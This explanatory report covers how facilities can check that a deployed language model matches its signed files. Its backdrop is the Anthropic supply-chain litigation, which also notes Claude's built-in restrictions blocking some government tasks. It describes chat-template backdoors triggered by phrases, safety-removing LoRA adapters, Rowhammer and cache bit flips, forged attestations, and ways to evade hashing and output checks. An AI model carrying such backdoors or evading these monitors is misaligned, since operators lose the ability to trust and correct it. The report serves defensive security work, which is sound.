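The Department relied on a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during military operations, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) also describes Anthropic's evidence, much of it from a declaration by the company's head of public sector. According to that evidence, once Anthropic hands the model over to the Department or one of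 its contractors, the model is static, and the company can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces the old one. The Department and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it for use.

The government did not rebut this evidence, and it changed its argument. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. In later filings, the government called the threat "model poisoning" and said that real-time access to a deployed model was not the Department's "true concern".

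On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and struck down one of the designations, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor access to deployed models. The law concerns sabotage by an adversary, and she saw no articulable basis for suspecting Anthropic of it. She observed that many of the Department's technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. The Department had not explained why its own testing would fail to find hidden biases.

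The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, had suggested at the hearing in May setting aside the worry about a real-time kill switch and considering the model's unpredictability, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic said it has no back door or kill switch, and the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

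This second law, from 2018, defines supply chain risk more broadly. The majority held that it covers manipulating a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law requires intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings can both stand. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was listed as ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

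A signed manifest would help with the government's first accusation but do little about its second. If someone at the vendor somehow changed the deployed weight files, their hashes would no longer match the manifest. But a poisoned update would arrive with a valid signature, and a 2-of-3 rule within the company would not stop it if the company's leaders wanted the update poisoned. The restrictions that the appeals court discussed are a third case, because the vendor meant to sign a model that refuses certain tasks by design.

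Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the company couldn't alter its tools without the military's permission, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A facility's best protection against its vendor is probably to be careful about granting that permission. It can require two of its own staff to approve each new version, compare the old and new models on its own test questions, and keep the old one ready in case the new one misbehaves. Tests can miss a well-hidden trigger, and an old model becomes less useful as newer ones improve, so the facility can only delay trusting the vendor's next release.

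## What can change after the file has passed its check?

A developer signs files, but a model's answers are computed from numbers in an accelerator's memory. To produce an answer, a server reads the weights, rearranges them, combines them with other files and the user's text, and keeps working copies of its results. Someone can interfere at any of these points without changing the signed file.

### From disk to accelerator memory

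Suppose a facility verifies the 2 TB model from the earlier example, stored in 400 files, before each load. At 2 GB per second, the check takes about 17 minutes, so the program reads the first file about a quarter of an hour before the last. The serving software then opens all 400 files again by name. If someone has replaced the first file since it was checked, the server will load the replacement. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

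The facility can avoid loading a file that changed in storage after its check by reading each file only once. The loading software copies the file into the server's main memory, hashes that copy, and uses the same copy if the hash matches.

When the file passes its check, the bytes in main memory are still identical to the signed file. The original hash stops applying once the loading software rearranges them. The software may split a 512 MB matrix into eight 64 MB pieces, one for each of eight accelerators, and no hash in the manifest matches any of these pieces. It may also join matrices or change their number format. A per-tensor hash stays valid slightly longer, until the software splits, joins or converts that tensor. The pieces then travel over a connection to the accelerators, where they stay in memory for as long as the server runs, possibly for weeks.

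Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, warn that an attacker with access to this connection or to GPU memory could alter the weights after the check. They base this warning on how the systems are built and do not demonstrate an attack. They also say that operators are tempted to save the result of an old check and reuse it, because hashing on a conventional processor can take several minutes for 100 GB and tens of minutes for a model close to 1 TB. The saved result becomes wrong if anyone changes the weights afterwards, and an attacker can forge it.

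They propose hashing the weights on the accelerator, as Sentry does, and repeating the check while the model is in use. One of their example commands repeats it every 30 seconds. Reading the weights that often is practical, since a GPU with a memory bandwidth of 1 TB per second can read 80 GB in 80 milliseconds, although hashing takes longer. Repeated checks would catch a lasting change, unless an administrator had switched them off.

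### What else shapes an answer

The chat template, the tokenizer, the configuration, any adapters, and the serving software also affect a model's output, and all of them are ordinary files that exist before the server starts. A signed manifest can list them, but many go unsigned. Liu and Tsai point out that a signature on a model's files covers only what the repository ships. The serving software usually comes from somewhere else, and a facility may make its own adapters months later.

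The rest of the data that affects the model's output appears only during use. It includes the conversation so far, any text retrieved from a document collection, the attention cache (stored calculations on the text the model has already processed), and the intermediate values that each layer passes to the next. Nobody can sign this data in advance, because it doesn't exist yet and differs between requests. A facility can still hash a document when it joins the collection, and a server can compute a checksum when it fills part of the cache. These measures detect later changes, but they can't show that the document was harmless or the cache correct to begin with.

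### Chat templates and adapters

In many systems, a chat template is a small program that runs on every request. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could do by editing only this program. Their altered templates had fewer than ten extra lines and gave the model a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a trigger phrase. The attacker needed to be able to replace the template, but did not need to modify the weights or the server.

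The experiment covered 18 openly available models from seven families, on four kinds of serving software. When the trigger appeared, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 percent to 15 percent. In a separate test, models inserted web addresses chosen by the attacker more than 80 percent of the time. Without the trigger, performance did not measurably change, so ordinary testing on arrival would probably miss the backdoor.

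The attack also worked on agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or email. On one benchmark, two models carried out the attacker's task in 61 and 69 percent of triggered cases, and a third did so in 19 percent. The rate was below 1 percent without the trigger. Most of the benchmarks' defences made little difference because they examine messages and documents, while the hidden instruction is in the template. One defence more than halved the attack's success rate on one model but also left the agent unable to do its normal work.

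*BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same weakness, with the hidden text placed before either the user's message or the operator's standing instructions. Fogel and colleagues also uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, and its security scanners raised no warning. A malware scan in a facility's staging area would probably miss them too.

A manifest check would detect the edit if the manifest covers the template. A GGUF file stores the template and weights together, so the file's hash covers both. The risk is greater once engineers inside the facility convert the model or adjust the template for local use. Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing the template with the developer's official version, but concede that this produces false alarms because many organizations have good reasons to customize theirs. A facility has few models, so it can avoid these false alarms by having two people review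 its customized template and then signing it.

Adapters need similar treatment. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA adapter with r = 8 contains 0.4 percent as many numbers as the matrix, yet it can undo much of a model's safety training. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with LoRA, and its refusal rate for harmful requests fell to about 1 percent on two tests.

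Even if each part is signed separately, someone could still load a genuine adapter with the wrong model or template. Spoczynski and Melara say that current attestation systems can't verify a combination of parts while still checking each part efficiently. At a single site, a local manifest could list the approved combinations, and the server could refuse to load any others.

### Memory faults in graphics processors

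An attacker without permission to write to the weights in memory may still be able to damage them. Most computer memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. A program that reads some rows of memory very rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits belonging to someone else's program. Researchers call this effect Rowhammer.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to produce Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card. They flipped eight bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, and used some of them to attack five image-recognition models. The attacker had to be able to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, and memory error correction had to be off.

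The damage depended almost entirely on which bit flipped. In the 16-bit format tested, flipping the top bit of a typical weight's exponent multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. In the worst of 50 attempts on each model, flips of this kind cut average accuracy across the models from 71 percent to about 0.1 percent. Flips in less significant bits made almost no difference.

A failure that complete is easy to notice. Work on language models has looked for changes that are smaller or more useful to an attacker. *SBFA* (2025) reports that one well-chosen bit flip can compromise a language model. Earlier attacks on models with eight-bit weights needed between three and ten. An attack called PrisonBreak, which Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) cite in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, used at most 25 flips to make a model answer requests it had been trained to refuse. *TFL*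 (2026) allows up to 50 flips and aims at a chosen target. Its test machine's main memory had almost 5.5 million bits that Rowhammer could flip, which would have given an attacker many to choose from.

Even mild damage may leave visible signs. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) found that some bit flips that had a smaller effect on accuracy also made models produce frequent blank spaces and line breaks. An attacker may therefore have to accept a weaker effect to avoid detection.

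### Tampering with attention caches

Many users' requests begin with the same text, usually the operator's standing instructions. To save time, serving software processes this text once and caches the result for every request to read. One changed number in that cache can then affect all those users.

Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, used software to flip single bits in the shared cache of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They chose each of the 16 bit positions equally often. In 79 percent of 2,400 trials, at least one answer changed but the output did not collapse into nonsense. The output collapsed in 7 percent, and no answer changed in the remaining 14 percent. Users whose requests began with different text from that stored in the damaged cache were unaffected. The effect did not fade over the next 100 requests,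 because the serving software kept reusing the damaged cache.

Their second study changed one of about seven million numbers in the cached text by a quarter to a half of its value. Because a changed answer may still be correct, the study counted how many correct answers became wrong.

| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Python programming | 13% | 0.3% |
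| Trivia questions | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% |

Some of this harm is no worse than normal variation. Even without tampering, processing the same questions in different groups made 1.5 percent of the multiple-choice answers wrong. The damage fell almost entirely on questions that the model sometimes got wrong anyway. In the trivia test, such questions made up 11 percent of the total and accounted for all of the harm. Yamamoto and Matsuura conclude that people who monitor the answers will mistake the damage for ordinary errors.

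The shared text in this study told the model to refuse medical questions. With 11 of the 30 flips, the model refused but then made a medical claim. This happened on only two of the test questions, so it is weak evidence that a flip can disable a safety rule in general.

Yamamoto and Matsuura cite an attack in which someone with full read and write access to the cache replaces whole stretches of a conversation's cache with material prepared in advance. They also cite an attack that needs no hardware fault or write access and causes a request to read the cache of a different prompt.

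A simple checksum protects well against accidental bit flips and Rowhammer. In the first of Yamamoto and Matsuura's studies, the server computed a hash of each shared block when the block was complete and checked it before each reuse. This caught all 120 test flips with no false alarms or measurable slowdown, although the test machine's processor and GPU shared one memory, which reduced the check's overhead compared with most servers. A flip that occurs between the check and the GPU's next read can still affect one batch of requests. The maintainers of vLLM, the serving software in the tests, declined to add the check because they thought the attack implausible in current deployments.

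An attacker who uses retrieved documents doesn't need to attack the hardware. Fogel and colleagues note that models can't reliably distinguish their operator's instructions from instructions hidden in a retrieved document. Documents probably enter most facilities far more often than models do.

### Accidental errors and error-correcting memory

Bits also flip by accident, for example when radiation or a worn-out chip disturbs a memory cell. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, faults in GPU memory interrupted training 72 times in 54 days. At that rate, a facility with 64 GPUs would have one such fault about every six months. The system detected these faults, but Meta attributed six more interruptions to silent corruption, in which hardware produces wrong results and reports no error.

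Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores a few extra check bits beside each small group of data bits. The common version corrects one wrong bit in a group and detects two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error in a different bit, which the memory then flips by mistake.

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory works very well against scattered accidental bit flips. If 100 random flips built up in an 80 GB GPU with five billion 16-byte groups, the chance that two of them landed in the same group would be about one in a million. The real risk is higher because a failing chip can damage several neighbouring bits at once. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell cards with ECC built into the memory chips switch it on automatically. ECC is optional on the A6000, where Lin and colleagues found that it slowed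 machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent and used about 6.5 percent of the memory.

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised worried owners to switch ECC on. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then showed that this was not enough. With ECC off, its stronger attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs, up to 23,500 times as many as GPUHammer. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused about one error an hour that the memory detected but could not correct. The tests produced 94 of these errors and one that the memory missed. A detected error stops the GPU until someone resets it, so ECC turned nearly all the remaining corruption into crashes, which are much better than wrong answers.

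More seriously, an ordinary user's program could take full control of the computer while ECC was on. An attacker with that control doesn't need further memory faults, because they can directly overwrite the weights or replace the checking software. On the test machine, the attack took four days to prepare and less than two minutes to run.

NVIDIA responded on August 21, 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, summarizes the new advice for its members. They should watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review who shares each GPU, and combine ECC with IOMMU isolation, which limits the parts of the computer's main memory that a GPU can reach. NVIDIA says proper isolation can block or substantially limit the takeover. But Lin and colleagues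 report that the version of their attack that relied on the undetected error worked even with the IOMMU on.

ECC also does not detect a deliberate change made through ordinary software. When an administrator's program writes a new weight to memory, the hardware calculates new check bits to match it.

### Which changes matter behind an air gap

An air gap keeps out remote attackers, so each of these changes requires someone inside or a component compromised before it arrived. The changes differ greatly in how much access they require.

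| Change | Access needed | Can the attacker choose the effect? | Does a clean restart undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited template, adapter or configuration | Permission to write to the model's folder | Yes | No |
| Altered serving software | Administrator rights | Yes | No |
| Hidden instruction in a document | A way to add documents | Partly | No |
| Weights or cache overwritten in memory | Administrator rights on a running server | Yes | Yes |
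| Induced memory fault | Permission to run programs on a vulnerable GPU | Rarely | Yes |

Edits to text files and serving software look like the biggest concern, because they take the least skill, give the attacker precise control, and survive a restart. These files and software are also the easiest to sign, so a facility that verifies only its weights is neglecting a simple defence.

Induced memory faults matter much less for a frontier model. None of these studies flipped bits on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, which data centers generally use for the largest models. In many facilities, users can send prompts but can't run their own GPU programs. An attacker who could run programs there would already have broken into the server, and would probably find it easier to edit a file.

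The risk is higher for a small model on a workstation card that several people share. Sharing a machine is not unusual behind an air gap; researchers at three laboratories share Venado, for example. A facility can give each user a separate GPU or, on cards that support it, use NVIDIA's feature for dividing a GPU's memory among users. Lin and colleagues say that either arrangement prevents their attack on another user's model by keeping the two users' data apart in memory.

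If a facility reloads the model from verified files every night, an accidental bit flip or a one-time edit to the weights in memory can affect at most a day's answers. But an administrator who can write to memory can repeat the edit after every reload, so the facility would still need evidence from the running machine that the administrator can't forge.

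## Can hardware or output checks tie the running model to the signed file?

Evidence has to come from something a server's administrator doesn't control, or the administrator could forge it. A chip could use a key locked inside it to sign a description of what the server loaded, or a second machine could repeat some of the model's work and compare the results.

### From power-on to the first weight

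The hardware approach starts with verified boot. When the server starts, a small program built into the hardware checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. If a check fails, the server stops.

Verified boot keeps out unsigned software but leaves nothing for another machine to examine. Measured boot adds a record. Each program hashes the next one before starting it and adds the hash to a protected register r, using the rule

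r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(program)),

where ‖ means joining two values end to end. Software can extend the register in this way but can't set it directly. If an administrator starts an altered operating system, every later value changes, and the only way back to the expected value is to restart with approved software. The register records what started, though, and nothing after that. If someone exploits a flaw in the running operating system a week later, its value stays the same.

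The weights need a separate mechanism, because they sit on a disk and are far larger than any start-up program. Linux's dm-verity feature divides a read-only disk volume into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and builds a hash tree over them. Whenever the server reads a block, the operating system hashes it and checks it against the tree's root hash. If the block has changed, the read fails. A related feature, fs-verity, does the same for individual files. For a 2 TB model, the tree covers about 490 million blocks and takes up about 16 GB, less than 1 percent of the model's size.

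Checking each block as it is read removes most of the gap between checking a file and using it, but doesn't protect the data once it is in memory. As with Sentry's hashes, the root hash won't appear in an ordinary signed manifest, so staff have to verify the files against the developer's manifest, build the volume and countersign its root hash. As with a converted copy, a second engineer can rebuild the volume with the same settings and confirm that the root hash matches.

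### Protected memory and a signed report

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everyone else, including the computer's administrator. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and stops outside software from changing it unnoticed.

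The processor can also sign a report on what is inside. A verifier on another machine sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs that number along with the measurements in its registers. The verifier checks the signature using the chip's certificate, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares each measurement with a list of expected values.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a signed attestation that the trusted execution environment (TEE) "actually ran the code that the customer wanted to run". This isn't enough to verify a model, because an approved program can still load tampered weights.

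### What the report has to cover

| Measurement | What could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|
| Processor and accelerator firmware | Altered firmware that gives false measurements |
| Operating system and serving software | Code that skips the weight check or edits the weights |
| Root hash of the weights | A different set of weights |
| Template, tokenizer, configuration and adapters | A hidden instruction or an unapproved adapter |
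| Link between the virtual machine and its accelerators | A genuine report from someone else's accelerator |
| The verifier's random number | An old report, sent again |

Engineers can include the weights in the report in two ways. They can put the root hash in the virtual machine's start-up settings, which the processor measures along with the operating system. The report then shows that an approved operating system started and was configured to reject any block that doesn't match that root. Alternatively, an approved loading program can hash the weights as it reads them and add the result to a register before it answers any requests. TDX can support this because it has registers for measurements made after start-up. The first method stops the server from loading bad weights, while the second only lets the verifier detect that it has loaded them.

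Someone who can log in to the virtual machine could still overwrite the weights afterwards, and the report would look the same. The approved software should therefore offer no login and no way to add new code. To change anything, an administrator would then have to start a different version, which would have a different measurement.

Once the serving software splits matrices among accelerators, the pieces don't match any hash in the manifest. Measuring the code also helps here. If the verifier confirms that an approved program received the right weights and split them, staff can infer that the pieces are right. That inference is only as reliable as their review of the program.

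### Checking the report inside an air gap

Connected customers usually send these reports to an online verification service. A server that combines an Intel processor with NVIDIA accelerators needed two services, one from each vendor, until Intel and NVIDIA began offering a joint one. An isolated facility can't contact these services, so it has to run the verifier itself and import what the verifier needs.

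The vendor's root certificate is another trust root and, like the developer's signing key, should arrive by a separate route. The facility also needs revocation lists, the expected measurements of approved firmware, and a certificate for each chip, which it can collect when it buys the machine. Intel lets data centers keep a local store of its certificates and revocation lists, and NVIDIA publishes signed files of expected measurements for its firmware and drivers. No vendor can supply the expected measurements for the facility's own software and weights, so staff have to calculate them, preferably with two engineers building the software independently.

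Whoever controls this list decides which servers count as genuine, so it shouldn't be controlled by the administrators who run the servers. Dual authorization is well suited to changing its entries.

Every firmware update changes a measurement. If the facility installs the update before importing the new expected value, a healthy server will fail its check. If the facility never removes the old value, an attacker can reinstall firmware with a known flaw and the server will still pass. The staff can accept both values for a few days while they update the servers, then delete the old one. The vendor's lists also go out of date, so they should arrive as often as the developer's release list.

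### What current accelerators can attest

NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs support confidential computing. They can sign reports about their own firmware and settings, and they receive encrypted data from a protected virtual machine.

The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit group behind the SL5 draft, found two large gaps. Thiergart and colleagues write that Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the computer's main processor. The accelerator does not control these protections itself, so they fail if that TEE fails. They also note that commercial vendors' threat models exclude physical attacks. Their draft calls for accelerators that can deny the host computer access to memory, regardless of what software the host runs.

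Researchers have shown that hardware can tie the running model to the signed file. Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator isolates its own memory and its firmware attests to the sequence of tasks it runs, so nobody has to trust the main processor. They warn that such features take years to develop, so a facility can't add them to hardware it has already bought.

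Hardware attestation of weights on the accelerator is also mostly still planned. Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, say their system can already hash on GPUs, but they list hardware attestation of the result as a future capability. That attestation depends on TDX Connect, an Intel design that extends a protected virtual machine to include its accelerators. NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, encrypts data across a whole rack of accelerators, according to VentureBeat. That would protect weights moving between chips, but it wouldn't show which weights they are.

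At present, an attestation report can cover the weights only through the main processor. Its TEE can attest that approved code read the right weights and sent them to a genuine GPU in protected mode.

### Attackers who can touch the machine

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on protected computing that use a small device placed between the processor and its memory. Intel (2025) summarizes two of them. WireTap lets an attacker read encrypted data as it passes and work out some of the contents. Battering RAM redirects memory accesses so that the attacker can read and write memory inside Intel's older SGX environments, which directly threatens integrity.

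The third attack, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), reached newer machines. The researchers built a device from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, where earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. It exploits the fact that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result. The researchers used it on an Intel server whose status was fully trusted and up to date, and extracted the key used to authenticate the machine's reports.

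They could use that key to sign false reports for software running with no protection. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU programs outside any TEE while passing NVIDIA's check. SecurityWeek quotes their explanation that NVIDIA's scheme uses the protected virtual machine as its trust anchor, which is the dependence that worried the SL5 Task Force.

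The vendors did not dispute the results. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigations. Intel (2025) also maintained its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated an update can't fix the encryption in current processors, so they expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

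Chuang and colleagues add that the server versions of these protections dropped memory integrity guarantees that Intel's earlier version for personal computers had. Intel now documents two integrity modes for TDX, one logical and one cryptographic. A facility worried about tampering would presumably want the cryptographic one.

Even behind an air gap, a technician with administrator rights might be able to carry out this attack. The attacker needs a few minutes with an open server and also has to compromise its operating system. A remote attacker can't get physical access, and a visitor probably can't compromise the operating system. Stealing the key from one machine would be enough to forge reports for others.

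Unlike most cloud customers, a facility owns its machines and controls the room, so it can protect them physically. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestation reports only from listed processors in places known to be physically secure. A key stolen from a processor bought elsewhere would then be useless. To protect the listed machines, the facility could require two people to be present whenever anyone opens a server. Attestation would still be useful because it stops an administrator who works only through software.

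### Hashing the weights on the GPU

A more direct check is to hash the weights where the model uses them, as Sentry does. Gan and Ghodsi designed it with insiders in mind, and cite an intern who sabotaged AI models at ByteDance. In their tests, the GPU hashed the 8.6 GB GPT2-XL in about a tenth of a second, or nearly 90 GB per second, if their largest speedup was for the hash that ran slowest on an ordinary processor. Signing the result took another 9 milliseconds.

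At that rate, 32 GPUs, each holding 62.5 GB of a 2 TB model, could hash their shares in about 0.7 seconds. Repeating the check every 30 seconds, as in Spoczynski and Melara's example, would take a little over 2 percent of the GPUs' time. This estimate is rough because it scales up from a model with 1.6 billion weights. Spoczynski and Melara are more optimistic and think the fastest GPUs could check a terabyte in seconds under ideal conditions.

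Hashing also gives the same answer on different hardware. Gan and Ghodsi got identical hashes on four types of GPU.

The check can miss a change that someone makes and reverses between two checks. If an edit lasts d seconds and the checks run every T seconds, the chance of catching it is d/T when d is less than T and the attacker doesn't know the timing. A server that checks every 30 seconds has a 20 percent chance of catching a 6-second edit. An attacker who can see the schedule can avoid being caught, so the checks should run at unpredictable times.

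An altered serving program could also keep two copies of the weights, answering requests with an altered copy and using the clean one for the check. A matching hash would then show only that a good copy exists in memory. Hashing the weights therefore also requires attestation of the code around it, for which Gan and Ghodsi suggest using protected environments on GPUs.

### Rerunning a sample of answers

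Output checks examine what users receive, so they can catch faults unrelated to the weights. In 2025 a bug in Anthropic's serving software stopped the model from choosing the most likely words, which put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English prompts. The bug went unnoticed for weeks, and hashing the weights would not have revealed it.

The obvious check is unreliable: sending the same request to a trusted machine and comparing the answers. Machines running the same weights often give different answers because of the rounding differences that also affect GPU conversions. The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. One team sent the same prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with deliberate randomness switched off and received 80 different answers.

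Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found a way to allow for this. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible token i a score ℓᵢ, and common serving software then adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ.

The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. If the verifier has the seed, it can reproduce the noise exactly, and only rounding differences remain. For each token t* in the server's answer, the verifier finds its own preferred token t̂ and calculates the gap z(t̂) − z(t*), which is zero if the tokens match.

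Suppose the verifier's totals for two tokens are 5.50 and 5.49. If the server chose the second, rounding could easily explain it. If the second token's total was only 3.00, rounding is very unlikely to explain the choice, and something else about the server is probably different.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models of 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each of nine configurations. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. The team changed one thing at a time and counted the tokens needed to detect each change reliably at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The table also includes their fingerprint method, which compares values from inside the model.

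| Deviation | Tokens needed when rerunning (8-billion-weight models) | Tokens needed with fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Weights quantized to 4 bits | 100 to 500 | 1 to 4 |
| Attention cache stored in 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 | About 4, or up to 20 for the largest model |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Up to a few thousand | Can't detect it |

Results were worse for the 30-billion-weight model when the verifier had to tolerate several kinds of GPU, and the basic method missed both the temperature change and a simulated bug that chose randomly between the top two tokens 1 percent of the time. Both became detectable when the verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software as the server, which a single facility can usually arrange. If the facility's servers use a quantized copy, the verifier must use it too, or it will report the quantization as a fault.

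At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a site that scored 1,000 batches of answers a day would have to investigate about ten false alarms daily.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the check on a separate, isolated server. The check is designed to catch thieves who hide stolen weights in a model's answers, but it also detects other departures from normal behaviour. Checking an answer is 3 to 10 times faster than writing it, because the verifier can process all the tokens at once. Checking 1 percent of answers would add well under 1 percent to a facility's computing, but the facility would still need enough accelerators to hold a second copy of the model.

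If the administrator is the suspect, the serving machine mustn't choose the seed, because it could try many seeds until one gave the answer the attacker wanted. The verifier must also keep its choice of answers to check secret from that machine. A recorder between the server and its users could set the seeds, keep the answers and choose afterwards which ones to check. Karvonen and colleagues describe a simpler test that needs no seed because the user sets the temperature to zero, but they warn that a dishonest provider could use the right model for those requests alone. They haven't tested speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a smaller model drafts the text.

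### Fingerprints of intermediate values

Two versions of a model may choose the same token even when their internal calculations differ. Comparing those calculations reveals a difference much sooner than comparing tokens, but sending all of them to the verifier would take at least 4,096 numbers per token in a modern model.

Karvonen and colleagues compress each token's intermediate values into a short fingerprint. If a is the list of D values for a token, the server computes the fingerprint f = Pa, where P is a random matrix with k rows and k is much smaller than D. The verifier repeats the calculation on the server's text to get its own fingerprint f̂, then measures the distance ‖f − f̂‖. Random matrices of this kind roughly preserve distances, so a large difference between the original lists usually remains large after compression.

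The fingerprints are small. On Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.3 bytes per token were enough to detect the 8-bit cache almost perfectly. The size rose to about 7 bytes per token for the 30-billion-weight model when the server and verifier used different GPUs. An earlier method called TOPLOC, which records the 128 largest values in the final layer, needed 32 bytes for the same accuracy.

Fingerprints have a serious weakness against sabotage. Karvonen and colleagues explain that they show the right model could have processed a text, but not that it wrote the text. A server could produce an answer by any means, run the genuine model over it, and send perfect fingerprints. The researchers consider this a modest problem for their purpose, since a provider that uses a cheaper model to save money would lose the savings by running the real one as well. That added expense would not deter a saboteur, who isn't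 trying to save money.

An attacker can also try to evade the fingerprint check. *TensorCommitments* (2026) tests its own verification scheme against an attacker who tampers with weights, intermediate values or prompts while keeping the last layer's values almost unchanged. A method that checks only that layer could miss the tampering.

### Statistical tests of responses

A statistical test checks whether a large collection of answers looks like it came from the expected model. It needs no seed and no cooperation from the server's operator, so it is popular for checking commercial services. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with Meta's weights. The paper's own method identifies models from the distribution of their single-token answers.

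These tests are good at detecting the wrong model or heavy quantization, but much weaker at detecting small differences. Karvonen and colleagues report that one of them, which compares each answer with about 100 reference answers, couldn't reliably tell an 8-bit model from the original. A simpler test, based on the probability the trusted model assigns to each token, needed 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect some changes as rerunning with a known seed did. An attacker could also defeat it by adjusting the temperature until the average matched the expected value.

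*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that numerical noise can reveal which serving software and type of GPU produced a model's answers, using the answers alone. The tests covered four serving programs and three hardware devices. A facility might use this method to detect that someone had moved a model to an unapproved server. However, a legitimate hardware change can also look like tampering if nobody has recalibrated the test.

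### Small, targeted changes

An administrator could edit the weights in memory so that the model gives a wrong answer only when a request mentions a particular material. However rarely that trigger appears, hashing the weights on the GPU will catch the edit if it is still there at the next check and the hashing code computes and reports the hash correctly.

The main obstacle for an output check is the trigger's rarity. If the verifier reruns a random 1 percent of all answers, its chance of rerunning at least one affected answer is about 10 percent after 10 affected answers, 63 percent after 100, and 99 percent after about 460. An attacker who needs only a few wrong answers will probably succeed. Rerunning every answer to the facility's most important questions would be a better use of the second machine than rerunning a random sample.

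The verifier also has to detect the altered answer. Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for most purposes, and an altered answer of 300 tokens would be only 3 percent of a 10,000-token batch. Looking for unusually large gaps within single answers should work better if the attacker uses words the genuine model would hardly ever choose. Where two tokens are almost tied, the attacker can pick either and blame rounding. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much data a thief could hide this way. On a 30-billion-weight model, their detector limited hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of what an answer could otherwise carry. A saboteur would have similarly little freedom, although changing one word can ruin an answer.

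A statistical test would almost certainly miss the edit, since a few wrong answers barely affect an average. None of the output checks would detect a backdoor that was present when the developer signed the model, because the trusted copy would give the same bad answer.

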